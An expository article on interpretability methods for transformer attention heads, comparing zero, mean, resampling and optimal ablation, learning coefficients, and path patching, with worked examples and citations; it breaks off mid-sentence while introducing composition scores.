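# Learned-complexity measures and ablation as ways to identify what attention heads do

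## Attention heads and two ways to test what they do

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Most current language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Training sets the numerical weights inside every head, and nobody assigns a head its job. Working out what a trained head does is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations.

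Researchers can test a head in two broad ways. In ablation, they replace the head's output while the model runs and record how much worse the predictions become. In the other, they shift the head's weights slightly in many directions and measure how tightly the data constrain them. The main measure of this kind, the local learning coefficient, comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many different weight settings give the same predictions.

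Ablation is the older of the two methods. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) switched off heads one at a time in trained models and found that most were dispensable. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) pruned 38 of a translation model's 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. From 2021 researchers turned to circuits, groups of units that together perform an identifiable computation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights alone what heads in very small transformers compute, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied one type of head across 34 models, using more than 50,000 ablations. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) introduced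 learning coefficients for single heads in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, using a two-layer model of about three million parameters. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) then compared the geometry of the weights with intervention effects in Pythia-1B, a public model with a billion parameters and 154 saved training checkpoints.

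### How a head works

A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position, called the residual stream. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and each later unit computes something from it and adds the result back. Because the units only add, the vector at any depth equals the original encoding plus the outputs of all earlier units, so it makes sense to ask what a single unit contributes. Attention heads move information between positions, while MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the vector at each position separately. Ji and colleagues call one head or one MLP block, together with its weights, a component. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 components.

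A head has four weight matrices. Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector at position $i$. Two of the matrices turn this vector into a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and a key, $k_i = W_K x_i$. The head compares the query at the current position with the key at every position up to and including that one, and the softmax function converts the resulting scores into positive attention weights that sum to one:

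$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad j \le i,$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Queries and keys therefore settle which positions the head draws on. What it brings back from them depends on the other two matrices. $W_V$ turns the vector at each position into a value, the head averages the values using its attention weights, and $W_O$ maps the average back into the residual stream:

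$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j .$$

The model adds $o_i$ to $x_i$, and the head has done its work at that position. (These are the standard formulas, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give them in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field; like the survey, they leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.)

An attention head chooses which positions to attend to separately from what it writes, and this can make it promote wrong completions. Elhage and colleagues describe a head in a one-layer model that helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". When the current token is "in" or "at", the head attends back to "keep". Its output then depends only on "keep", so it raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" in either case. Because the head cannot store each combination separately, it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

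### Measuring a change in predictions

Both kinds of test need a number for how much the predictions have changed. The usual one is next-token loss. If the model gives probability $p$ to the token that really comes next, the loss at that position is $-\log p$: about 0.69 for a probability of one half, 1.39 for a quarter, and zero for certainty. The loss of a model with weights $w$ on $n$ texts of $K$ tokens each is the average

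$$\ell_n(w) = \frac{-1}{n\,(K-1)}\;\sum_{i \le n}\;\sum_{2 \le k \le K} \log p_w\!\left(t_{i,k}\mid t_{i,1},\dots,t_{i,k-1}\right),$$

where $t_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th token of text $i$.

Loss registers only the probability of the token that actually occurred. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole distributions. For a trained model that predicts $p$ and a modified model that predicts $q$, it is

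$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

with the sum running over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

Suppose that after "The cat sat on the" a model gives 0.5 to "mat", 0.4 to "sofa" and 0.1 to "floor", and that tampering with a head swaps the probabilities of "sofa" and "floor". If the next word is "mat", the loss at that position does not change, but the KL divergence from the original predictions is about 0.42. Tampering can also lower the loss on real text, because no trained model is perfect, but it cannot bring the KL divergence below zero. Ji and colleagues chose the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions partly because it makes the trained weights an exact minimum, which is an assumption in the mathematics of the learning coefficient.

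### Four types of head

Wang and colleagues sort the heads of their two-layer model into four types, and the same names recur throughout the literature on small transformers.

A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. In "Barack Obama", it attends from "Obama" to "Barack" and writes information about "Barack" into the vector at "Obama".

A current-token head attends almost entirely to the token at its current position. For example, at "ago" in "two years ago", it attends to "ago". Wang and colleagues found one such head and say they do not fully understand its role.

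An induction head continues a repeated sequence. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat" as the next token. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which has already marked the first "sat" as a token that follows "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches that mark, so it attends to the first "sat" and promotes that token. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on repeated sequences of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and promotes that same token in its output (copying). Because the tokens are random, memorised common phrases don't help, and a head that passes the test must apply a general rule.

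Multigram heads mostly store common phrases. A multigram is a frequent sequence of tokens, with or without gaps, such as "Chamber of Commerce" or "prevent … from". The category is loose because Wang and colleagues put every head that did not qualify for another type into it. Some of these heads specialise in closing brackets and quotation marks, which is closer to following a rule than to storing a list of phrases.

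These labels describe different kinds of facts. "Previous-token" describes where a head attends, "induction" describes the procedure it follows, and "multigram" describes roughly what its weights contain.

### What "what does this head do?" can mean

The loose labels reflect an ambiguity in the question of what a head does. The question can mean how much the model depends on the head, what type of algorithm the head runs, which text it helps the model process, or which later components use its output. The answer to one of these questions may not predict the answers to the others, and a method that answers one may not answer the rest.

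Michel and colleagues measured dependence by setting the output of each of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder of an English–French translation model to zero, one head at a time. Only eight removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and four of those eight raised it. Michel and colleagues describe a head whose removal does no harm as "redundant given the rest of the model". Kadem and Zheng (2026) stress in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of this work, that if two heads do the same job, removing only one may do no harm, while removing both may do a great deal. A head can therefore do something definite even when the model, with its other heads intact, depends on it little.

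Voita and colleagues assessed the importance of heads separately from their algorithms. They ranked heads by their contribution to the model's top prediction, then examined the attention patterns of the high-ranking ones to see what they did. Some were positional, meaning that at least 90% of the time their strongest attention went to the same relative position, in practice the token before or after. Others followed syntactic relations, such as verb to object, and one head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. When the researchers pruned the model, the positional and syntactic heads were removed last. (The review by Kadem and Zheng wrongly lists positional heads among the least important.) In these translation models, then, heads with a recognisable role also tended to make a large contribution. The pruning figure measures something slightly different from Michel's,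 though, because Voita and colleagues retrained the encoder as heads were removed, so the remaining heads could take over lost work. It shows how few heads the task needs, which may be fewer than the original model was using.

Two heads can run the same algorithm on different kinds of text. Of the two induction heads in the model that Wang and colleagues studied, one is more involved in repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, the kind common in computer code. How much a model depends on a head also varies with the text. Michel and colleagues repeated their head removals on a second test set from another domain, for both their translation model and the language-understanding model BERT, and the effects on the two sets correlated at above 0.5. This is good evidence that heads important in one domain tend to be important in another, but many heads could still matter in only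 one kind of text.

The previous-token head shows why later components belong on the list, because much of its value depends on what an induction head does with its output. In a model with a single such pair, removing either head would stop the copying of "cat sat" and could do equal damage. A damage score alone could therefore not distinguish the previous-token head, which only passes on the identity of a neighbouring word, from the induction head, which searches the whole context for a match.

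### Changing outputs and changing weights

An intervention on activations (the vectors a network computes while it processes a text) leaves the head's weights unchanged. The researcher runs the model on some text and replaces $o_i$, the vector the head would add to the residual stream, with zero, an average, or the head's output on a different text. The later layers then use the substitute. The resulting change in loss is the ablation score, which measures the effect of that particular substitution on these inputs.

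Perturbing a head's weights changes the entries of $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, so the head computes a different function. It may attend to different positions or write different output, and the change applies to every text the model could receive, even if the researcher measures the loss on only a sample. Researchers usually apply many random perturbations to test how far the weights can move before the predictions get worse. The learning coefficient summarizes the result as one number, which is higher when the data constrain the weights more tightly.

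Some weight changes don't affect a head's output. For example, doubling every entry of $W_V$ and halving every entry of $W_O$ leaves the output the same on all inputs, so an ablation experiment cannot detect this freedom. The learning coefficient does depend on it, because each direction in which the weights can move without increasing the loss lowers the coefficient. Roughly, ablation measures what the model would lose without the head's contribution, while the coefficient measures how precisely the head's weights have to be set. A head might therefore matter a lot to the model even if its weights can be quite imprecise.

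The two operations are still closely related, because a change to a head's weights affects the rest of the network only through the head's output. Ji and colleagues show that inserting the output changes caused by a weight perturbation into the original model gives the same predictions as the perturbed model. In this sense, a weight perturbation is an activation intervention in which the head's own altered weights, rather than the researcher, determine the replacement output. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest reading the learning coefficient as "a kind of ablation" that averages over typical disturbances of the weights.

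Both procedures produce numbers that need interpreting, not a description of the head's function. An ablation score depends on the substitute, on which heads the researcher removes together, and on the measure of damage. The same heads can look unimportant by one measure and important by another. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports that ablating one group of heads in Pythia-1B on natural text left the loss almost unchanged but sharply lowered the logit of the correct token, the raw score that softmax converts into a probability. The logit changed about 60 times as much as the loss, compared with about 3.4 times in another model, OLMo. The paper interprets the gap as a sign that later layers rebuild what the ablation removed. That may be right, but softmax depends only on differences between logits, so an equal drop in the logits of all the candidate tokens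 would also leave the loss unchanged.

Measuring the learning coefficient doesn't require choosing a substitute, but a single value doesn't identify what a head has learned. A head that stores several hundred phrases about dates and one that stores as many place names could well have similar coefficients. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that geometry alone cannot determine which computation a change in geometry reflects. Wang and colleagues expected the coefficient to track complexity, but had no prior reason to think that complexity would correspond to their four types of head. To find out, they had to classify the heads independently of the coefficient, using attention patterns and the tokens whose prediction worsened most under ablation.

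## Replacing a head's output with zero, a mean or another input's value

To score an ablation, a researcher runs the model twice on the same text, $x$. The first run is ordinary and gives the predictions $M(x)$. In the second, the researcher replaces the head's output $o_i(x)$ at each token position $i$ with a substitute $a_i$, which gives new predictions $M(x;a)$. The ablation score is the average damage over many texts,

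$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the new predictions have moved from the original ones. Researchers who score predictions against the real next token subtract the original loss from the new loss instead.

To affect only one head, the replacement has to happen before the code combines the heads' outputs. Many implementations join the weighted averages from all the heads in a layer into one long vector, then multiply it by a large matrix that holds every head's $W_O$. Before the multiplication, each head has its own block of entries, so zeroing one block removes one head. Afterward, every entry mixes contributions from all the heads, so zeroing a block removes part of every head's contribution. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares the two placements on a copying task. The two sets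 of head scores were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two top-five lists had no heads in common.

### The substitutes

Zero ablation sets $a_i=0$ at every position, so the head adds nothing to the residual stream.

Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a reference dataset. A global mean averages over both texts and positions and puts the same vector everywhere. A per-position mean averages over texts only, so each position gets its own vector:

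$$\mu=\mathbb{E}_{x',\,j}\big[o_j(x')\big]\quad\text{(global)},\qquad \mu_i=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[o_i(x')\big]\quad\text{(per position)}.$$

On ordinary text, where almost any word can appear at any position, the two means should be similar after the first few tokens. On prompts that follow a template, they can differ a lot. If the eleventh token is always a person's name, then $\mu_{11}$ is the head's typical output at a name. Replacing the head's output with $\mu_{11}$ preserves whatever the head does at names in general and removes only the information about which name it was.

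A per-position mean can also leak information about the text. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) averaged over 20,000 prompts of varying length and noticed that only the longest prompts reach the last positions. If only one prompt reaches a position, the mean there is that prompt's own output. They therefore pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

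Resampling ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another text, $a_i=o_i(x')$, where $x'$ is drawn at random from the same dataset. The result depends on the draw, so researchers average over many draws. In a more targeted version, counterfactual ablation, they choose $x'$ to match the original text $x$ in everything except the detail under study, for example the same sentence with different names.

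Li and Janson added optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big)\big].$$

No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so it was estimated by starting from the mean and improving it by gradient descent. In principle, no substitute that is independent of the current text can score lower than $a^*$. A random substitute's score is an average of the scores of its possible values, and an average cannot be smaller than the smallest value in it.

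Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of attention heads in reasoning models, split a head's output into a part that is the same for every text and a part that varies:

$$o_i(x)=\mu_i+\delta_i(x).$$

This makes it easy to see what each method removes.

| Ablation | Substitute | What it leaves in place | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Nothing | The constant part and the varying part |
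| Global mean | $\mu$ | The average output | Differences between texts and between positions |
| Per-position mean | $\mu_i$ | The average output at each position | Differences between texts |
| Resampling | $\mu_i+\delta_i(x')$ | The average and the usual spread of outputs | The match between output and text |
| Optimal | $a^*$ | Whatever a fixed vector can supply | Differences between texts |

Resampling also adds something: $\delta_i(x')$ is real information about the wrong text.

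The reference dataset matters as much as the formula, because the mean includes anything the head does the same way on every text in that dataset. Suppose a head raises the probability of a name where one is likely to come next, and every prompt in the dataset ends just before a name. Mean ablation would leave that contribution in place, and the head would score close to zero. With a mean from general text, where most words are not names, the same head could score highly.

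### A head that outputs 5 + x

An example shows how far the scores can diverge. Suppose a head outputs a single number, $5+x$, where $x$ is $+1$ on half of all texts and $-1$ on the other half, so the output is either 6 or 4. The loss is the squared error between the substitute and the true output.

Zero ablation is off by 6 half the time and by 4 the other half, so its mean squared error is $(36+16)/2=26$. Mean ablation substitutes 5, which is always off by 1, so its mean squared error is 1. Resampling substitutes 6 or 4 at random. It is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its mean squared error is $(0+4)/2=2$. Substituting an arbitrary constant $a$ gives a mean squared error of $(a-5)^2+1$, which is smallest when $a$ is the mean, 5.

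If the 5 becomes 50, the head's output is 51 or 49, and zero ablation gives a mean squared error of $(2601+2401)/2=2{,}501$. Mean ablation still gives 1, resampling 2 and the best constant 1. In general, for a head whose output has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the error is $\mu^2+\sigma^2$ for zero ablation, $\sigma^2$ for the mean and the best constant, and $2\sigma^2$ for resampling.

The zero-ablation score has grown almost a hundredfold, yet the head carries no more information about the text than before. The increase matters to someone who plans to delete the head and put nothing in its place, but not to someone studying what the head picks up from the text, because a fixed bias could supply the 50 without any attention.

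The mean is also the best constant here because the example is so simple. Li and Janson explain that the mean is the best constant under squared error when everything after the head is linear in its output, but that it can be an arbitrarily poor choice in a real transformer, which is highly nonlinear. Suppose that a later component takes the head's output $a$ and computes $(a-5)^2$, and that the loss is now the squared error in this result. The original outputs of 4 and 6 both give a result of 1. Mean ablation substitutes 5, which the head never produces, so the result drops to 0 and the loss is 1. Resampling gives a loss of 0 because 4 and 6 give the same result, and so does replacing the output with the constant 4. Zero ablation gives a result of 25 and a loss of 576.

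### Is zero a fair test?

The usual objection to zero ablation is that it puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. If a head's output is always near 50, training has shaped the later layers to work with values near 50 but has not constrained what they do with 0. Performance may then drop because those layers respond erratically, not because information was lost. Kadem and Zheng give this as a reason to prefer mean ablation, which lowers the risk of activations that never occur in normal operation.

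Li and Janson make the objection more precise by separating two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the head supplied about the text. Spoofing is the harm from false information that the substitute introduces, either because the model processes the text as if it were a different one or because the substitute conflicts with what other components have computed. For example, a classifier with two equally likely inputs might rely entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information disappeared, a sensible model would give each label a probability of one half, for a KL divergence of 0.69. If the component instead carries its value for the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of one, and the divergence is infinite. The component normally produces that substitute value half the time, so using familiar values does not prevent spoofing.

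Li and Janson go further, arguing that "off-distribution" is a poor criterion for internal components. Other activations in the network nearly determine the value of any one component, so almost every replacement, including resampling, creates a combination that never occurs naturally. They instead judge a replacement by whether later computation responds to it as missing or misleading information. One way to make zero a neutral value is to train the model with dropout, which switches off random units so that the rest of the network adapts to their absence. Dropout does not help with a model already trained without it, and it encourages the network to spread each job over many components, which makes individual components harder to interpret.

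Park and colleagues defend zero ablation on different grounds. They wanted to know how turning off a group of heads completely affects a model's test scores, and zero ablation tests this directly. They accept that it is aggressive. They treat a large drop in scores only as evidence that the model needs the heads when tested by complete removal, and do not claim that it accurately measures the heads' normal effect.

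This is a reasonable defence for a limited claim. It fits pruning, where the aim is to remove heads and keep a working model. But even there, an engineer can delete a head and add its mean output back as a fixed bias with almost no extra computation, and Li and Janson note that some pruning methods train a constant to replace what they remove. A high zero-ablation score therefore does not prove that a head is hard to do without. Zero ablation has a clearer advantage on narrow datasets, because it also removes contributions that are the same on every prompt, which a mean from those prompts would preserve.

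### Choosing a measure of damage

Besides next-token loss and KL divergence, researchers often score an ablation by accuracy or by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a particular wrong answer.

A standard test prompt for indirect object identification is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which a good model completes with "John". Suppose the intact model gives probabilities of 0.6 to "John", 0.1 to "Mary" and 0.3 to "the", and that after an ablation these are 0.3, 0.05 and 0.65. The loss on "John" rises from 0.51 to 1.20. The KL divergence from the original predictions is about 0.25. The logit difference between the two names is 1.79 both before and after, because "John" is still six times as likely as "Mary". Accuracy falls if the researcher takes the most likely token, which is now "the", as the model's answer, but does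 not change if the researcher compares only the two names.

Logit difference is useful for finding heads that affect which name the model predicts, but it misses heads that make the model predict a name at all. Loss and KL divergence detect both kinds but do not distinguish between them.

Loss and KL divergence measure different kinds of damage. Li and Janson give the example of a model that computes a good prediction and then adds noise that makes it no better or worse on average. Removing the source of the noise changes the predictions but not the loss, so the KL score is positive. A component may also hurt the model on one narrow task while helping on others. Removing it then gives a negative loss score on that task but a positive KL score. Loss is the better measure of whether a head helps the model, and KL divergence is the better measure of whether it contributes to the model's behavior.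 KL divergence also needs fewer texts, because it compares whole distributions.

Accuracy is the coarsest of the four, since a large change in probabilities can leave the top answer the same. It also has little room to fall when the model was barely above guessing before ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested models on true-or-false logic problems, and one of them, Gemma 2 2B Instruct, got only 57% right before ablation. A small drop in accuracy on such a task could mean that the components do not matter or that the model had little accuracy above chance to lose.

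### How much the choice changes the results

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the choice between zero, mean and resampling ablation can materially affect the results and may change which circuit a search finds. These differences need not come from sampling noise, since scores can be highly repeatable under one method and still change under another. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* reports that, with the ablation correctly placed, the ranking of 144 heads by zero ablation was nearly the same on one set of prompts as on a held-out set (a rank correlation of 0.974).

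In 2024, Li and Janson separately ablated each component of GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, on the Mary-and-John task and recorded the KL divergence. The average score was 0.058 under zero ablation, 0.056 under resampling, 0.041 under mean ablation and 0.0035 under optimal ablation. For the median component, the optimal score was 11% of the zero score, 18% of the resampling score and 33% of the mean score. Since the optimal constant contains no more information about the text than the other substitutes do, Li and Janson attribute the other scores' excess over the optimal score entirely to spoofing. On this account, most of a typical ablation score on this task measures the harm done by the substitute rather than the loss of what the component contributed.

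The ranking of components by importance also changed with the ablation method. Li and Janson treated counterfactual ablation, which substitutes a component's output on the same sentence with different names, as the best existing measure of lost information. Zero ablation's ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the counterfactual ranking, compared with about 0.83 for both mean and resampling ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation. The comparison somewhat favours methods that, like counterfactual ablation, preserve what all the prompts have in common. Zero ablation removes this shared part as well, so some of its disagreement may reflect a difference in what it measures rather than error.

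The choice of substitute also affected how a circuit that researchers had worked out by hand for the same task compared with other circuits. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how closely the remaining model's predictions match the full model's. Under mean, resampling and counterfactual ablation, an automated search found smaller circuits with 84–85% less KL divergence than the hand-made one, which made the human analysis look poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less KL divergence than the hand-made one.

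#### Reasoning heads

Park and colleagues met the problem in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that learned to write out long chains of reasoning from a larger model's examples. They identified "reasoning heads", which were active in this model but not in the model it was built from, and "base heads", which were active only in the original. In a pilot on problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, they ablated five heads of each kind using per-position means. Both ablations cut the score from about 60 to about 50, so mean ablation barely separated the two groups. Park and colleagues attribute this to the reference data, in which the prompts varied so much in length, content and stage of reasoning that no average was a good stand-in. They used zero ablation for the main experiments.

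Zero ablation produced differences, but they form no clear pattern. On AMC problems, removing the reasoning heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0 and removing the base heads lowered it to 53.0, so the base heads appeared to matter more. On the 2025 AIME, a harder competition, removing the reasoning heads had the larger effect, lowering the score from 26.6 to 16.6, while removing the base heads lowered it to 23.3. An AIME year has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Zeroing a third group, heads from a circuit for trivia questions, reduced the small model's score to zero on all four benchmarks. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the same kind of ablation raised both AIME scores.

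A collapse to zero on every benchmark looks more like general breakdown than the loss of one skill. A good mean or optimal ablation of the trivia heads could help distinguish the two. In the pilot, mean ablation may have failed to separate the reasoning heads from the base heads because the model depended on both groups about equally on that test. Larger differences between groups do not by themselves show that a method is better, since spoofing can also produce them.

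#### Conclusions that hold under both zero and mean ablation

Several studies from 2026 ran their tests with both zero and mean replacement. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Replacing their outputs with zero lowered the score by 40.6 points, and replacing them with their means lowered it by 36.3, a gap smaller than the variation between random subsamples of the data. On a separate arithmetic test, the drops were 60.2 and 55.4 points. Removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6 points. The conclusion that the five identified heads are important for mathematics holds with either substitute.

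Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, had a more mixed result. They looked for the heads that two Llama models use to classify the sentiment of sentences in Indonesian and four related languages. They tested each set of heads in two ways: a knockout, which ablates the selected heads and records the share of accuracy lost, and a keep-only test, which ablates all the other heads and records the share of accuracy retained. For comparison they used equally large sets of other heads, including some with relevance scores near zero. The averages over the five languages for the 3-billion-parameter model were:

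| Test | Heads selected | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout: accuracy lost | Circuit | 29.9% | 16.0% |
| Knockout: accuracy lost | Near-zero relevance | 5.8% | 5.6% |
| Keep-only: accuracy retained | Circuit | 90.9% | 64.0% |
| Keep-only: accuracy retained | Near-zero relevance | 62.1% | 69.9% |

The knockout conclusion held, although the gap between the circuit and the comparison heads shrank. The keep-only conclusion did not hold, because under zero ablation the heads with almost no measured relevance preserved more accuracy than the circuit. A keep-only test replaces more than 600 of the model's 672 heads at once, so the replacement values affect the outcome far more than they do in a knockout of about fifty heads. Nur'aini and colleagues also used mean ablation to decide which heads to keep in the circuit, which gives the circuit an advantage in the mean-ablation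 columns.

Zero ablation did less damage than mean ablation in the circuit knockout, even though Nur'aini and colleagues describe it as the harsher method. The 5 + x example shows why zero ablation can be much harsher, but this isn't necessarily so in a nonlinear network when the metric is accuracy. Replacing a head's output with a mean can push the model towards a particular wrong label, which a zero might avoid by letting the other heads' outputs determine the label.

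Li and Subramani ran the broadest check, on five models and six tasks. They built a circuit for each task from the heads and MLP blocks that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples. They then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on every task. With one of their two ranking methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, so the circuits were important but not specific to their tasks. When they repeated the experiment with per-position means, the difference was 1.6 points. Across 180 combinations of model, circuit and task, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97.

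That is strong evidence for large groups of components but weaker evidence for single heads. Li and Subramani's circuits contain tens of components, and in the two Gemma models more than 90% of those are MLP blocks under the same ranking method. When they built circuits from individual MLP neurons instead, the correlation between zero and mean ablation fell to 0.80–0.86, although the main conclusions still held.

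## Path patching and joint ablation

An ablation score combines all the effects a head's output has on the prediction. The output enters the residual stream, where any later component can read it, and ablation removes it for all of them. Suppose head A raises the correct token's logit by 2 through a later head, B, and lowers it by 1.5 through another, C, while head D raises it by 0.5 directly. If these effects add up, ablating either A or D lowers the logit by 0.5, and A's score does not show that its effects pass through B and C. Scoring B and C separately would not show this either, because their scores do not identify where their inputs come from. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about patching heads one at a time.

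Path patching changes a head's output only on chosen routes to later components. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* to find out how GPT-2-small solves the Mary-and-John task. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of routes through a network.

### The procedure

The researcher chooses a sender head $h$, a receiver $r$ and two texts. The receiver is usually the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. The clean text $x$ produces the behaviour under study. The corrupted text $x'$ resembles the clean text but lacks the information the behaviour depends on. For the Mary-and-John task, the corrupted sentence follows the same template with three unrelated names, so no name occurs twice.

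1. In the clean run, the model processes $x$, and the researcher saves every head's output.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes $x'$, and the researcher saves the sender's output, $o_h(x')$.
3. The model processes $x$ again, with the sender's output set to $o_h(x')$ and every other head's output held at its clean value. The researcher saves the input that the receiver would get, $\tilde r$.
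4. In the final run, the model processes $x$ with the receiver's input set to $\tilde r$ and no other change. Everything after the receiver computes normally.

The effect of the route is the average change in some measure $m$, here the logit difference between the two names:

$$\text{effect}(h\to r)=\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\big[m(M(x))-m(M(x;\,r\leftarrow\tilde r))\big].$$

The third step is meant to isolate the route. Without it, the corrupted output would change the outputs of the heads between $h$ and $r$, and those changes would reach $r$ too. The MLP blocks still respond, however, so a "direct" route in this procedure may pass through one or more of them.

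### Two circuits traced by route

Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked backwards from the prediction. Only a few late heads had a large effect when the receiver was the final residual stream. Three of them, the "name movers", attend to the correct name and copy it, while two others lower its logit. The researchers then took the name movers' queries as receivers and found that these depended on four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. The values of those four heads depended on heads that detect the repetition, two of which are induction heads. The full circuit has 26 heads.

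Unusually, the induction heads here mainly give later heads a signal of where the repeated name first appeared, rather than promoting a next token. The researchers tested this on the repetition-detecting heads as a group, by replacing their outputs with those from altered sentences. Changing the position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the four steering heads did. Changing the names but keeping their positions had less than 8% of that effect. A head can therefore pass the standard test for an induction head and still serve a different purpose in a particular circuit.

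Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used routes to test the usual explanation of induction itself. Their method gives every route its own copy of the input. In a network with two layer functions, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add to the residual stream, the output is

$$x_0+f_0(x_1)+f_1\big(x_2+f_0(x_3)\big),$$

where all four copies normally hold the same text. A hypothesis names the routes that matter. Those copies receive the clean text, the rest receive the corrupted text, and a good hypothesis leaves the loss on each token almost unchanged.

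They applied this to two induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP blocks. In the simplest explanation, an induction head takes its query and value directly from the tokens and its key from a previous-token head. This explanation scored 28.2% on a scale where 0% is no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter and 100% reproduces the loss on every token. Adding routes through first-layer heads that attend to the current token raised the score to 48.6%, and allowing matches of up to three tokens raised it to 55.2%. Allowing one of the heads to copy words that tend to recur, whatever came before them, raised it to 73.5%. The label "induction head" was accurate for these heads, but the simplest version of the algorithm explained less than a third of their effect.

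### The route to a bracket-closing head

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues used path patching to test whether first-layer heads in their two-layer model help a second-layer head to close brackets. The receiver is head 1:5 (layer 1, head 5, both counted from zero). When they mean-ablated this head, 98% of the tokens whose prediction worsened most fitted a bracket-like pattern, a category that includes quotation marks.

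They suspected that head 0:7, in the first layer, supported head 1:5. At the end of training, ablating 0:7 damaged the same kinds of predictions as ablating 1:5. At step 8,500 of about 50,000, 0:7 had instead helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". Ablation could not show whether, by the end of training, 0:7 predicted closing brackets itself or supplied something that 1:5 depended on.

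The researchers first mean-ablated the layer-0 multigram heads, which include 0:7, and saved the resulting output of 1:5. They then ran the model normally, replacing only 1:5's output with the saved one. The other second-layer heads still received the ordinary first-layer outputs, so any rise in loss had to come through 1:5. The freezing step is unnecessary in this model because no other head lies between layer 0 and 1:5, and only the final readout comes after 1:5. The researchers used mean activations instead of a corrupted text.

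The researchers repeated this at checkpoints throughout training, on artificial sentences with parentheses. Ablating head 1:5 itself sharply raised the loss. On nested parentheses, disrupting only its input from the layer-0 multigram heads also raised the loss, starting around the time those heads seemed to change roles. On unnested parentheses, the same intervention raised the loss while the model's induction heads were forming but had little effect by the end of training.

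The difference plausibly arises because, with a single pair of brackets, the head only has to find an opening bracket. After "(a (b) c", it must also register that one of the two opening brackets is already closed. The experiment is evidence that information passes from the layer-0 group to 1:5 for nested brackets. Because the researchers ablated the group together, the experiment does not show how much 0:7 contributes. It also does not show whether the information enters through 1:5's queries, keys or values.

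Path patching identified a group of senders, a receiver and a behaviour. A learning coefficient for head 1:5 is a single number. Computing it on bracket-heavy text could show that the head's weights matter there, but not that the head depends on layer 0. Learning coefficients still helped in finding the route, because changes in the layer-0 heads' coefficients on simple phrases led the researchers to suspect a new role.

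### Connections read from the weights

Composition scores estimate how strongly two heads are connected without running the model on any text. K-composition, which Wang, Hoogland and colleagues take from Elhage and colleagues, measures how far a later head's keys can depend on what an earlier head writes. Write $W_{OV}=W_OW_V$ for the matrix that maps the sender's input to its output, and $W_{QK}=W_Q^{\top}W_K$ for the matrix that the receiver uses to compare positions. The score is

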